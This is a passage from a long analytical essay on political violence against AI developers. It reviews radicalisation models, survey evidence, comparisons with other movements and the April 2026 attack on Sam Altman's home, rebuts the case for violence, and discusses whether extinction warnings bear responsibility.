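Almost everyone who opposes AI stays peaceful, so researchers have very few cases from which to learn what makes someone violent. They have studied this for longer in other movements, such as the Italian and German left of the 1970s and al-Qaeda. Most of their models describe people who join a violent organisation, so they may fit someone acting alone less well.

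### A staircase and two pyramids

In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam compared the path to terrorism to a staircase, with fewer people on each floor and fewer choices open to them:

- **Ground floor:** people judge whether their treatment is fair. Most never leave this floor.
- **First floor:** those who feel wronged look for a remedy, such as a better job or a say in decisions.
- **Second floor:** those who find no remedy direct their anger at an enemy, often with encouragement from leaders.
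- **Third floor:** a few adopt the morality of a violent organisation, in which killing is a duty.
- **Fourth floor:** they join a small secret group and divide the world into us and them.
- **Fifth floor:** they attack, having learnt to override the inhibitions that stop most people from killing.

The model predicts that fair treatment and a real say in decisions will prevent more violence than arresting people at the top, because others will climb up to replace them. A 2011 review by Lygre, Eid and colleagues found support for many of the psychological processes on the individual floors, but not for the claim that people move through the floors in order.

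The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko think there is more than one path to violence. They separate the radicalisation of opinion, in which someone comes to approve of violence, from the radicalisation of action, in which someone comes to commit it. They draw each as a pyramid with most people at the bottom.

| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal duty to use violence | Commits terrorist violence |
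| Third | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Second | Sympathises with the cause | Campaigns lawfully |
| Bottom | Does not care about the cause | Does nothing |

People can skip levels or go back down, and someone's level in one pyramid is a poor guide to their level in the other. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that about 99% of people with extreme opinions never act on them. Some people without extreme opinions do act, because a friend asks them to or because they want excitement or revenge. In McCauley and Moskalenko's surveys, willingness to protest lawfully and willingness to break the law for a cause were related but distinct. This counts against the idea that campaigning is just an early stage of terrorism.

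The pyramids describe these differences better than they explain them. McCauley and Moskalenko list a dozen mechanisms to explain why someone moves up, including personal grievance, love and the thrill of taking risks. With so many to choose from, a researcher can explain almost any attack afterwards without having been able to predict it.

### Needs, friends and splinter groups

Arie Kruglanski's model has three parts: needs, narratives and networks. The need is for significance, the feeling that one matters. Humiliation, failure or a chance to become a hero can make this need urgent. A narrative presents violence as a way to gain significance, and a network of people whose opinion matters to the person accepts that narrative. The model predicts that violence will be most common where all three are present. It also suggests that a peaceful group can reduce the risk by giving someone another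 way to feel that they matter.

Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski tested parts of this in 2017 with data on nearly 1,500 American extremists. Those who had failed at work or in relationships, or who had radical friends, were more likely to have used violence. But everyone in the data was already an extremist, so the study cannot show how they differed from the millions of people who lose a job or a partner and hurt nobody. Wanting to matter is also common and leads people to do harmless things such as volunteering, so it cannot explain on its own why some turn to violence.

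The sociologist Donatella della Porta looks at groups more than individuals. She studied left-wing violence in Italy and West Germany, partly through the life histories of militants. Her account begins with a large protest movement in decline. Most members leave, and small factions compete for those who remain, some by being more militant. Harsh policing that doesn't distinguish peaceful protesters from violent ones helps these factions, because it makes the state look like an enemy. If a faction then goes underground, its members lose touch with anyone who might disagree with them.

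Della Porta and Sidney Tarrow found that small-group violence became more prominent in Italy between 1966 and 1973 as mass protest faded. Della Porta's model predicts that violence will come from splinter groups after a crackdown or a decline in protest. Its main weakness is that she chose movements that had produced violence. Elsewhere, repression has sometimes just ended the protests, and it can be hard to tell whether harsh policing caused violence or responded to it.

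### When peaceful routes seem closed

Moghaddam and della Porta both give an important role to the belief that voting, courts, protest and regulation can no longer bring redress. Some survey evidence supports this. UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Life events and change in support for political violence*, based on a 2023 national survey, found that people who said "I gave up on politics" tended to have become more supportive of violence, while those whose finances had improved tended to have become less supportive. Few other life events made a difference across the whole population. The study measured opinions, not acts, and some people may have given up on politics because they had already come to prefer force.

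Russell Lundberg, a professor of security studies, argues from history in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* that organisation usually prevents violence, at least at first, because it gives people with a grievance somewhere to take it. When robotaxis threatened New York's taxi and rideshare drivers, their 28,000-member union lobbied until the state withdrew a robotaxi proposal and the city let a testing permit lapse. The drivers did not turn to violence. Graduates who cannot find a first job because of AI have almost no such organisation. Lundberg thinks this keeps them quiet for now, but that they could become dangerous if someone organised them around the claim that the system will never help. One successful union is weak evidence for a general rule, though the Luddites' failed attempts at negotiation also fit it.

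People in the same place can disagree about whether peaceful methods still work. When someone shot at an Indianapolis councillor's home, apparently over a data centre, opponents of data centres elsewhere were winning votes and getting projects delayed. Peaceful methods can also work too slowly, which matters more to someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years than to someone worried about noise. This makes it difficult to test the idea that people turn to violence when they lose faith in peaceful methods, because a researcher who knows that a person turned violent can nearly always find some peaceful method that had disappointed them. A better test would ask a large group of activists what they think peaceful methods can achieve, then follow them for years.

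### How well the models fit the April attack

Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Altman's home, fits parts of several models. The staircase model fits his essays better than what is known of his life. The essays identified an enemy and praised a Warrior who kills for his ideas, but nobody has shown that a violent organisation recruited him, and the activists he talked to online discouraged violence. According to HSToday, nobody has identified a personal stake either, though fear for humanity might count as one.

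The two-pyramids model fits his case better. If prosecutors are right about the document they say he was carrying, he had come to see killing as a personal duty. His known activism before that consisted of posts, essays and an interview, so he would have gone from lawful activity to attempted murder without breaking the law in between. The model is consistent with this, but also with nearly every other route, so his case is not strong evidence for it.

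Kruglanski's model accounts for the heroic figures in the essays, but its network element fits less well because no friend or group is known to have encouraged Moreno-Gama. Strangers' admiration for Luigi Mangione may have served as a substitute. Della Porta's model fits worst, because Moreno-Gama was not among the Stop AI members whom police had arrested over their blockades, and he did not belong to an underground faction.

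One case is not enough to choose between these models. Researchers know about his essays because of the attack, and someone who wrote equally alarming essays but stayed at home would have attracted no attention. Without such people for comparison, nobody can say which of his beliefs or experiences mattered. Acute psychosis, which his lawyer says he was experiencing, is another possible explanation.

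### Why a good test would still fail

A base rate is how common something is in a population. Suppose 107 million American adults fear that technology could end humanity, a figure roughly based on the 41% who told YouGov in early 2026 that they were concerned about this. Suppose also that ten of them will turn violent, and that a test can correctly identify 99% of the people who will turn violent and 99% of those who won't.

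| | Will turn violent | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test says dangerous | 10 | 1,070,000 | 1,070,010 |
| Test says harmless | 0 | 105,929,990 | 105,929,990 |
| Total | 10 | 106,999,990 | 107,000,000 |

The test would probably catch all ten dangerous people, but it would also flag more than a million harmless ones. Only about 1 in 107,000 of the people flagged would be dangerous. Investigators could not watch that many people, and trying to might convince some of them that the state was their enemy.

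The figure of ten future attackers is invented, but the result hardly depends on it. With 1,000, more than 99.9% of the people flagged would still be harmless. No real test is nearly this accurate, and one that was right 90% of the time would flag 10.7 million people.

A larger share of the people flagged will be attackers if investigators start with a smaller and riskier group. If 1,000 people had each threatened a particular person and begun to prepare, and five of them would go on to attack, the same 99% test would flag about 15 people, including the five attackers. Specific threats and preparations are therefore much more useful to the police than opinions about AI. Police who relied on them would still miss an attacker who told nobody.

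### How many Americans support political violence?

Surveys of support for political violence may not be a reliable way to estimate the danger. The best-known series comes from researchers at the University of California, Davis, who have questioned many of the same people every year since 2022. They ask whether "force or violence" would be justified to achieve each of several political aims, and count people who answer "usually" or "always" for at least one. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* provides the earlier figures below, and *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) provides the later ones.

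| Year | Number of aims on the list | Violence justified for at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 32.8% |
| 2023 | 17 | 25.3% |
| 2024 | 17 | 26.2% |
| 2024 | 20 | 32.3% |
| 2025 | 20 | 35.6% |

The two figures for 2024 come from the same survey, so the six-point difference between them reflects a longer list of aims rather than a change in opinion. The aims also vary a lot. In 2025 the most popular were stopping illegal immigration (14.3%) and stopping police violence (13.2%), followed by reinforcing the police and protecting animal rights (11.9% each). A person who thinks border guards may use force could count as a supporter of political violence. None of the 20 aims concerned AI.

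Other questions in the same survey produced much lower figures. 2.5% thought violence was usually or always justified "in general" for an aim they supported, and 1.8% said they were very or completely willing to kill someone. That 1.8% would be between four and five million adults, far more than ever commit a political killing.

Support for political violence appears to have fallen in 2026. *Good News on Political Violence* (Kleinfeld, 2026) reports that it dropped on 51 of the 53 indicators in the latest UC Davis survey. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports that willingness to hurt people also fell across the political spectrum. The changes may be modest. *Study Finds Support for Political Violence Declining* (Knighton, 2026), an article on a gun-rights website, quotes the researchers' finding that no more than 9% strongly agreed with any of three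 statements about a possible need for violence, compared with a high of 9.3% a year earlier. Agreement also rose slightly among Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement, and more people overall expected a civil war.

Kleinfeld suggests that society "blinked" after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. She also considers whether people have redirected their anger from politicians to other targets, such as data centres, but thinks this explains little of the fall.

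Surveys can greatly exaggerate support for political violence. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier estimates ranged from 8% to 40%. Its four survey experiments, run in 2021 with 4,904 people, found two main problems. Questions about violence in general left people to imagine their own examples, and some people were barely paying attention. UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* explains that on commonly used scales, four of the five answers counted as accepting violence. Someone who clicks at random on such a scale has an 80% chance of being counted as a supporter, so if a tenth of the sample did this, they would account for eight percentage points of the measured support.

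The UC Davis researchers reduce this problem by not counting the answer "sometimes" and by using a randomly selected panel. But someone clicking at random through 20 aims would almost certainly pick "usually" or "always" at least once. The 1.8% who say they are willing to kill could also be mostly careless answers, since it would take fewer than 4% of respondents clicking at random to produce that figure.

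Westwood and colleagues had criticised Kalmoe and Mason's estimates of how many people hold violent views. Kalmoe and Mason replied that both teams' tests showed such views varying with the partisan context. This is a fair point about what affects people's answers, but it does not support the higher estimates.

Survey questions about political violence remain ambiguous even when respondents are paying attention. In HeraldNet, the researcher Kennedy writes that when he asked whether citizens are ever justified in using violence for political goals, almost 15% said they could be. Many were thinking of the American Revolution or the French Resistance, and only about 3% had the present-day United States in mind. Almost all thought violence should be a last resort after every peaceful and legal method had failed. So the belief that peaceful channels are closed, which has been used to explain terrorism,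 is also part of how ordinary people justify violence.

### What happened in other movements

Radical environmentalists and animal rights activists have come closest to waging a long campaign of sabotage against technology. British activists founded the Animal Liberation Front in 1976. The Earth Liberation Front began in Britain in 1992, when some members of the environmental group Earth First! wanted to continue sabotage after others had decided to drop it. Della Porta would expect this kind of split. In 2004 the FBI told Congress that the two fronts and related groups had committed more than 1,100 crimes in the United States since 1976, causing about $110 million of damage. Both fronts told their supporters to avoid harming people, and these American attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

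Some British activists in the wider movement went beyond that limit, moving from damaging laboratories to threatening the people who worked for them. In 2001, attackers beat Brian Cass, the managing director of the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences. Even so, decades of sabotage led to relatively little violence against people.

Within weeks of the first coronavirus lockdown in 2020, people in Britain had set fire to dozens of phone masts and abused telecoms engineers in the street. Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 British adults that year and found that those who believed 5G was connected with Covid-19 were angrier, and that angrier people were more willing to justify violence. The link was strongest among people who scored high on paranoia. The survey asked about attitudes and could not establish what caused them. The fires show that sabotage can spread quickly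 without an organisation or a long process of recruitment, though they also died down quickly.

The climate movement is in some ways the most useful comparison, because its members also warn of a catastrophe, set deadlines and complain that governments ignore them. Millions have marched, and some have blocked roads or thrown soup at paintings, but hardly any have attacked people. In 2021 the Swedish writer Andreas Malm argued in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* for destroying property that produces emissions, but few readers seem to have acted on his argument.

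Repression has not made the British climate movement violent so far, either. In July 2024 a judge sent five Just Stop Oil activists to prison for four or five years for planning to block London's orbital motorway, and the following spring the group announced that it would stop its disruptive protests. Shut the System, a small clandestine group that appeared in 2024 and has claimed acts of sabotage against companies, gives some support to Della Porta's model, but most people who left disruptive protest did not join a group like it.

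### What stops groups from escalating

Joel Busher, Donald Holbrook and Graham Macklin ask why most groups, including extremist ones, use less violence than they could. In 2019 they described five "internal brakes", or ways that members themselves prevent or limit escalation. They drew their examples from British jihadists, the British extreme right of the 1990s and the British animal liberation movement. Groups that campaign against AI have versions of all five brakes.

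| Brake | How it works | Among anti-AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Members think peaceful methods work at least as well | PauseAI argues that violence would wreck its cause. A pause needs governments, and an attack on one company cannot deliver it |
| Moral | Members regard some or all violence as wrong | PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence on principle |
| Identity | Members see themselves as people who do not do such things | Stop AI accepts arrest but calls itself non-violent |
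| View of opponents | Members avoid treating everyone on the other side as an enemy | Many AI company employees share activists' fears, but a Stop AI protester called a speaker a murderer |
| Organisation | Rules, leaders and training make violence less likely | PauseAI vets volunteers and moderates its chat server, and Stop AI says it expelled a founder and warned the police |

The strategic brake on violence may be the easiest to lose, because it depends on peaceful methods achieving something. Opponents of data centres can point to permits refused and projects delayed. PauseAI has signatures from politicians, but companies are still building more powerful systems. A group with several brakes can stay peaceful even if one stops working, and PauseAI's members might still reject violence on moral grounds or because they expect it to make things worse.

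Many local groups that oppose data centres are too new and informal to have a code of conduct. They may not need one, since neighbours who know each other can object when somebody proposes something stupid. The anarchist cells that sabotage power supplies in Europe lack most of these restraints, although they too may avoid killing people.

Busher and colleagues offer a way to describe how groups hold back from violence, but they don't measure how well each of these "brakes" works. A group's public condemnation of violence may also be meant more for journalists than for members. For anti-AI movements, the bigger limitation is that these brakes work only on people who care what the group thinks.

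### The UnitedHealthcare killing as a model

On 4 December 2024 a gunman killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, outside a hotel in New York. In an Emerson College poll later that month, 68% of voters called the killer's actions unacceptable and 17% called them acceptable. Among voters under 30, 41% called them acceptable and 40% unacceptable. Both acceptance figures are far higher than the 2.5% who endorse political violence "in general", but calling a killing acceptable in a poll is very different from wanting another one.

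People's feelings about the victim probably explain part of the gap. In February 2024, Scott Clifford, Lucia Lopez and Lucas Lothamer asked Americans to name the person they thought was doing the most harm to the country, then asked whether they would support ten acts against that person, from cursing at them to killing them. Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) reports that only about 30% rejected all ten. In a follow-up experiment, people endorsed far more aggression against the person they had named than against an unnamed leader of the opposing party. Someone may sincerely reject violence in principle but make an exception for a person they hate.

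In Zilinsky's *Very few Americans support actual political violence*, nearly 20% of respondents supported sharing a target's location, but very few supported lethal acts. Sharing a location is still dangerous because it could help the rare person who wants to attack the target.

Approval could encourage imitation by changing what a potential attacker expects. Mangione, who is accused of the killing, has received fan mail, donations and admiring memes. In Kruglanski's terms, someone who wants to matter can see that attacking a chief executive might make him famous and, to some people, a hero. The prospect of that approval could motivate him even if he belongs to no network. Leaders of AI companies attract similar resentment and could also become targets. Moreno-Gama's remark about "Luigi-ing" technology executives makes it plausible that the case had some influence on him.

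The case for a wave of imitation is weaker. In the sixteen months between Thompson's death and the attack on Altman's home, there was no series of similar killings of chief executives. Kleinfeld expected Kirk's murder to set off more violence, but the Bridging Divides Initiative then recorded the lowest level of threats and harassment against local officials since it began collecting data. She has no firm answer for why there were no copycat murders. Research on mass shootings is divided. Sherry Towers and colleagues found in 2015 that one shooting temporarily made others more likely, while Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek found in 2018 that the clusters could be due to chance.

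An imitator might also believe that the killing worked. The day after Thompson died, another insurer, Anthem Blue Cross Blue Shield, dropped a plan to limit payments for anaesthesia during long operations. Many people online credited the gunman, although doctors had been campaigning against the plan for weeks.

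## Do extinction warnings cause violence?

After the attack on Sam Altman's home, several people in the AI industry and the American government suggested that those who warn of extinction were partly responsible. That accusation combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the warnings make violence more likely, whether they would justify it, and whether the people who give them are to blame. Suppose a doctor discovers that a factory is poisoning a town's water and says so in public, and a furious resident burns the factory down. Her announcement made the arson more likely but did not justify it, and few people would blame her for it.

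### Does fear of technology go with support for violence?

The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 study in *Terrorism and Political Violence*, which GNET quotes as finding "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. Researchers usually call a link robust if it still appears when they analyse the data in different ways. Such a link can still be weak, and even if it is strong, nearly all fearful people may reject violence.

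An association also doesn't show what causes what. Fear of technology might make people readier to accept violence, people who already accept violence might be drawn to frightening stories, or something else might cause both. Researchers writing in DC Journal found that lonely people and people with anti-establishment attitudes tend to view technology more negatively. Armaly and Enders (2024) found in *Who Supports Political Violence?* that a sense of victimhood was among the strongest predictors of support for violence, along with authoritarianism, populism and white identity. Someone who thinks powerful people have cheated him could easily distrust both AI companies and elections, without either attitude causing the other.

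Support for violence is also associated with many other attitudes. *Fear, Loathing, and Support for Political Violence in the United States*, a UC Davis study based on a 2023 survey, found that it was strongly linked to racism, hostile sexism, antisemitism and four other kinds of hostility. Fear of technology may partly reflect a more general suspicion of other people.

Fear of technology is also much broader than fear of extinction. The researchers in DC Journal distinguished between worries about social media, pessimism about AI and a general dislike of modern life. A man who thinks smartphones have ruined his family may never have heard that AI could kill everyone, so we can learn little from his answers about the effect of extinction warnings.

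A group may be more likely than others to think violence is justified but no more willing to commit it. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* (Pear) compared Republicans and Democrats in the 2022 UC Davis survey. Between 35% and 50% of Republicans, depending on how strongly they identified with their party, thought violence was justified for at least one aim, compared with 25% to 27% of Democrats. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to threaten, injure or kill anyone. The same could be true of people who fear technology.

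Americans had become more pessimistic about AI by March 2026, but the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention found that support for political violence had fallen by mid-year. Fear of AI has probably grown since then. In September, a Politico poll found that most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). In October, Chapman University's annual survey found that Americans feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than climate change (Marketplace, 2026, *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*). The next UC Davis survey will be a better test of the autumn warnings' effect, although average support for violence can fall nationally while a few people become more dangerous.

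Whether people feel heard may matter more than how upset they are. *Fueling the fire* (2026) used a survey of 1,713 American adults around the 2024 presidential election to study anger and support for political violence. Dolan (2026), in *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored*, reports that intense anger tended to go with support for undemocratic practices only among people who thought politicians ignored them. The survey was about anger at an election and cannot prove cause. If fear of AI works in a similar way, a warning would be riskier among people who feel ignored by politicians.

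Researchers would learn more by repeating Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, in which people read headlines about extinction, and adding specific questions about violence. This would still measure opinions rather than violent acts, because attacks are far too rare to show up in a sample of a few thousand people.

### What the attacks themselves suggest

The suspect's own words are the best evidence that extinction warnings can contribute to an attack. Before the firebombing, Daniel Moreno-Gama told podcast interviewers that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". The document that prosecutors say he was carrying reportedly cites Dario Amodei's prediction that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026, and his estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly. The source for this is *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), a RealClearMarkets opinion piece critical of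 such warnings. If the piece is right, the warnings gave him some of his reasons, including at least one warning from the head of an AI company.

He might still have become violent without the warnings. His lawyer says he was psychotic, and a person in that state might have attached the same urgency to another fear. The warnings may also have influenced whom he attacked more than whether he attacked anyone.

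Other recent violence has no known connection with extinction warnings. Someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The US Department of Justice says opposition to AI data centres was among the motives for a foiled plan to attack a martial arts event at the White House in June, according to The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026). People could still become violent over AI even if every campaigner stopped mentioning extinction.

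### Does expecting the end of the world make people dangerous?

Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and so become readier to support or take extreme action. The Islamic State used a vision of the last days to press its followers to act quickly and to justify its brutality, since ordinary moral rules might not apply at the end of the world. White supremacist accelerationists have attacked people and infrastructure to hasten the end of the present order.

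These groups were violent, so studying them cannot show how often apocalyptic belief leads to violence. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans, or about 100 million adults, believed "we are living in the end times". Hardly any of them have attacked anyone because of that belief. In 1844 thousands of followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October. They were bitterly disappointed when he didn't, but did not take up arms. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, also expected a catastrophe.

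Whether believers turn violent seems to depend more on what they think they should do about the end than on whether they expect it. Miller's followers were waiting for God to act. Most extinction warnings about AI instead fit what the folklorist Daniel Wojcik calls "avertive apocalypticism", the belief that people can prevent a catastrophe. These warnings give believers more reason to act than Miller's followers had, but they are as much a reason to lobby a senator as to attack someone.

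AI campaigners also differ from anti-technology extremists in what they expect after a catastrophe. According to an article published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, the extremists expect an apocalypse that will sweep away the existing order and bring in a new one. Hoping for a better world after the collapse gives people a motive to hasten it, but those who think superintelligence will kill everyone have no such motive.

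### The argument for violence and what is wrong with it

One essay turns a familiar taunt into its title, *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence*. An attacker's reasoning might run like this:

1. AI will probably kill everyone soon unless someone stops it.
2. Lawful attempts to stop it have failed.
3. Attacking the people who build it would prevent the disaster.
4. It is right to hurt a few people if there is no other way to save everyone.
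5. Therefore it is right to attack them.

The extinction warning is only step 1, and a person can accept it while rejecting every other step. Step 1 is also uncertain, since nobody knows how likely extinction is or when it might happen. Even if a small chance of losing eight billion people is worth preventing, as an attacker could reply, an attack has to be judged by how much it would change that chance. If it turned the public against campaigners and so raised the risk from 10% to 11%, then by the attacker's own reasoning it would cause 80 million more deaths on average. A higher estimate of the danger doesn't strengthen the attacker's case, because it doesn't show that violence would reduce the danger.

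Step 2 is premature, because most people who worry about AI have never written to a politician or been to a protest, and the campaign for a pause only began in 2023. Campaigners have not yet persuaded governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so someone who expects disaster within two years has some reason for despair. But that lack of success is not evidence that firebombs would work.

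Step 3 is the weakest. A company can replace a murdered chief executive. If one company closed, its rivals would carry on, and if every American laboratory closed, developers in other countries could continue. An attack would also give governments a reason to treat peaceful campaigners as suspects, and would make it harder for politicians to agree with them publicly.

Step 4 resembles the case for using force to defend oneself or others. Most legal systems allow this only against an imminent threat that the defender cannot avoid by safer means. An engineer training a model does not pose an imminent threat in that sense, and the danger depends on a long chain of events that experts dispute.

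Letting individuals decide for themselves whether to use violence also creates a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If many people can each take a harmful step alone, one bad judgement is enough for it to happen. Suppose 1,000 people consider an attack that would do great harm, and each has a 0.5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would save the world. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one reaches that conclusion is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A person who is almost alone in thinking that violence would help should therefore suspect that he has miscalculated.

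### Is a treaty just violence by other means?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in the debate, and he rejects private violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after the attack on Altman's home, he argues for a treaty that would confine the expensive chips that train and run large AI systems to a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He admits that this means using force against anyone who refuses to comply, but says such force is "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

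State enforcement of a treaty does differ from a lone attack. A company would know in advance what the treaty prohibited and could avoid any force by obeying. Altman could not have complied with a rule known only to his attacker. States can also apply a rule to every company at once, while a lone attacker can only hit whichever one he can reach.

The distinction is less clear for countries that do not sign a treaty. In a 2023 essay for *TIME*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A reader commented on a reposted version, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that they knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-signatory that has not attacked first. The reader argued that Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor was unlawful and therefore not a precedent. So a state could also use force that is neither lawful nor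 easy to avoid.

A pacifist could consistently reject both the airstrike and the petrol bomb, but most people are not pacifists. They accept that police may arrest a polluter and that a neighbour may not burn down the polluter's house, even when both are trying to stop the same pollution.

### Who is to blame?

Two days after the attack on Altman's home, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports that people on X replied that AI executives had often warned of disaster themselves. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the rhetoric of campaigners for a pause or a ban "out of control" and said it had always had the potential to cause violence, according to *‘Existential risk’* (2026),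 an AFP news story.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, read some of the suspect's Discord posts and concluded that he had gone through "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric", as NonZero Newsletter reports. She correctly points out that he feared extinction, not job losses or environmental damage, and she worries about how such rhetoric affects vulnerable people. It is harder to tell from his posts whether the rhetoric changed him, because he may already have been afraid when he joined the server.

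*From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, from Garry's List, makes the harshest version of this criticism. It quotes Stop AI accusing OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth", and states as fact that the suspect read this language and decided that killing Altman was self-defence, though no court has established that. The criticism of the phrase is fair. Most people think a bystander may use force to stop a murder, so activists who reject violence should avoid describing their opponents' work as murder.

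Campaigners reply that they have consistently opposed violence. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI told AFP that "violence will not help" and urged frightened people to take non-violent action. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risks, thinks it is wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he accepts that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and wants an "active, ongoing effort" to prevent that. He is more persuasive than someone who flatly denies the risk, because he recognises that campaigners can reduce it without accepting guilt for the attack.

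Company leaders have helped to create the atmosphere they complain about. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage blames "AI evangelism", his term for executives presenting enormous disruption as inevitable. He told an event in Washington in July that this can create desperation in people vulnerable to extremism. Inevitability may be the more dangerous part of the message, because an executive who says nobody can stop AI is telling frightened people that lawful action is pointless. Campaigners who say AI could kill everyone usually add that governments can stop it.

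There is some experimental evidence that gloomy beliefs about AI put people off politics. In a study described in LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs found that seeing AI as a replacement for human labour made people less satisfied with democracy and less likely to take part in debates about future technology. However, the study was about jobs rather than extinction, and people who withdraw from politics usually become inactive, not violent.

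Altman responded within hours of the attack with a blog post that included a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it might deter the next attacker. He called the *New Yorker* profile "incendiary" and wrote that "words have power too", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He said he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack* (2026). But he also called fear and anxiety about AI "justified", and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

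Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* finds this hard to accept from someone who, like other AI chief executives, has spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. The blog post contains some of that language. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* makes a similar complaint about Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said that some of the ideas in circulation "do have consequences". A person who has just escaped a firebombing is entitled to ask for calm, but if warnings of extinction are irresponsible, that applies to executives' warnings too.

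Speakers are not responsible for someone else's firebomb if they warn sincerely, admit their uncertainty, name no one as a target and propose a lawful remedy. They deserve more criticism if they exaggerate, call particular people murderers or hint that ordinary morality no longer applies, but deserving criticism is not the same as being legally guilty. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, American authorities can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. General warnings of extinction fall far short of that standard.

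### Stochastic terrorism

People sometimes use the term "stochastic terrorism" when they blame speakers for violence the speakers did not order. "Stochastic" means random but following a statistical pattern. In 2011 an anonymous blogger popularised the term's current meaning, which is the use of mass communication to stir up lone attackers. Violence is then predictable overall, although nobody can predict who will commit it. A typical example would be a broadcaster who tells millions of listeners every night that a named doctor is a murderer.

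The idea is partly right, because a tiny effect on each person can matter when the audience is huge. If 100 million people hear a message and it raises each person's chance of attacking somebody by one in 50 million, we should expect two extra attacks. But nobody has measured an effect that small, so the claim that the violence was statistically predictable is usually a guess made afterwards. The message might also reduce the total number of attacks by leading other angry people into peaceful groups.

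The term "stochastic terrorist" also makes it hard to tell malicious speakers from honest ones, because some people use it only for speakers who want violence and others use it for anyone whose words might lead to violence. The broader definition could include a scientist who correctly reports a deadly danger or a journalist who exposes a corrupt company. People may also be tempted to apply the label to opponents and excuse similar language from allies.

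Lubrano told AFP that it is "actually not that accurate" to call these attackers lone wolves, because they belong to a digital ecosystem. Researchers would learn more about an attack by asking what the attacker read, who encouraged him and who tried to stop him than by calling the speech terrorism.

### How to give a warning responsibly

Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to say so, because people can't prevent a danger they don't know about. If that person kept quiet, frightened people would also hear about it from someone less careful. thezvi expects it to become harder to convey how dire the situation is without encouraging threats or violence. Speakers have some control over this through their choice of words. The table compares typical phrases with alternatives that a worried person could sincerely use.

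| Typical phrase | What a desperate listener might conclude | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "We are all going to die" | Nothing I do could make things worse | "I think there is a serious chance of this, and a treaty could reduce it" |
| "It's time to act" | Any action is better than none | "The committee votes next month, so write to your representative this week" |
| "These people are murderers" | I may use force to stop them | "These companies are taking a risk that the law should forbid" |
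| "Nobody can stop this" | Lawful action is pointless | "Governments can still decide how this goes, and here is what they could do" |

The alternative wordings give the listener something to do and leave the decision with institutions instead of individuals. Judging by research on fear appeals, they are also likely to recruit more people. Granulo thinks hearing that AI's future "can be shaped through democratic choices" could change people's beliefs about AI and jobs, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026). Nobody has tested whether any of these wordings prevents violence.

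Careful wording can still be alarming. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is very alarming, but it is conditional, so it leaves open the possibility that nobody will build it. A speaker who thinks extinction is 90% likely should not say she thinks it is 10% likely to keep people calm. If listeners found out, they would have good reason to distrust everything else she said, including her advice against violence.

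Piazza (2026), a political scientist, argues that the way politicians, commentators and influencers respond to an attack has a large effect on public attitudes to violence, and that condemnation works best when it comes from all sides. For AI, that would mean executives and the campaigners trying to stop them condemning an attack together. A potential attacker who fears extinction would probably listen to campaigners more than to executives, because he already believes the campaigners about the danger.

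The hardest case is a speaker who privately expects lawful efforts to fail. She should not promise her audience that a petition will save them, but she can truthfully say that an attack would make those efforts even less likely to succeed.

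## How have governments, companies and activists responded?

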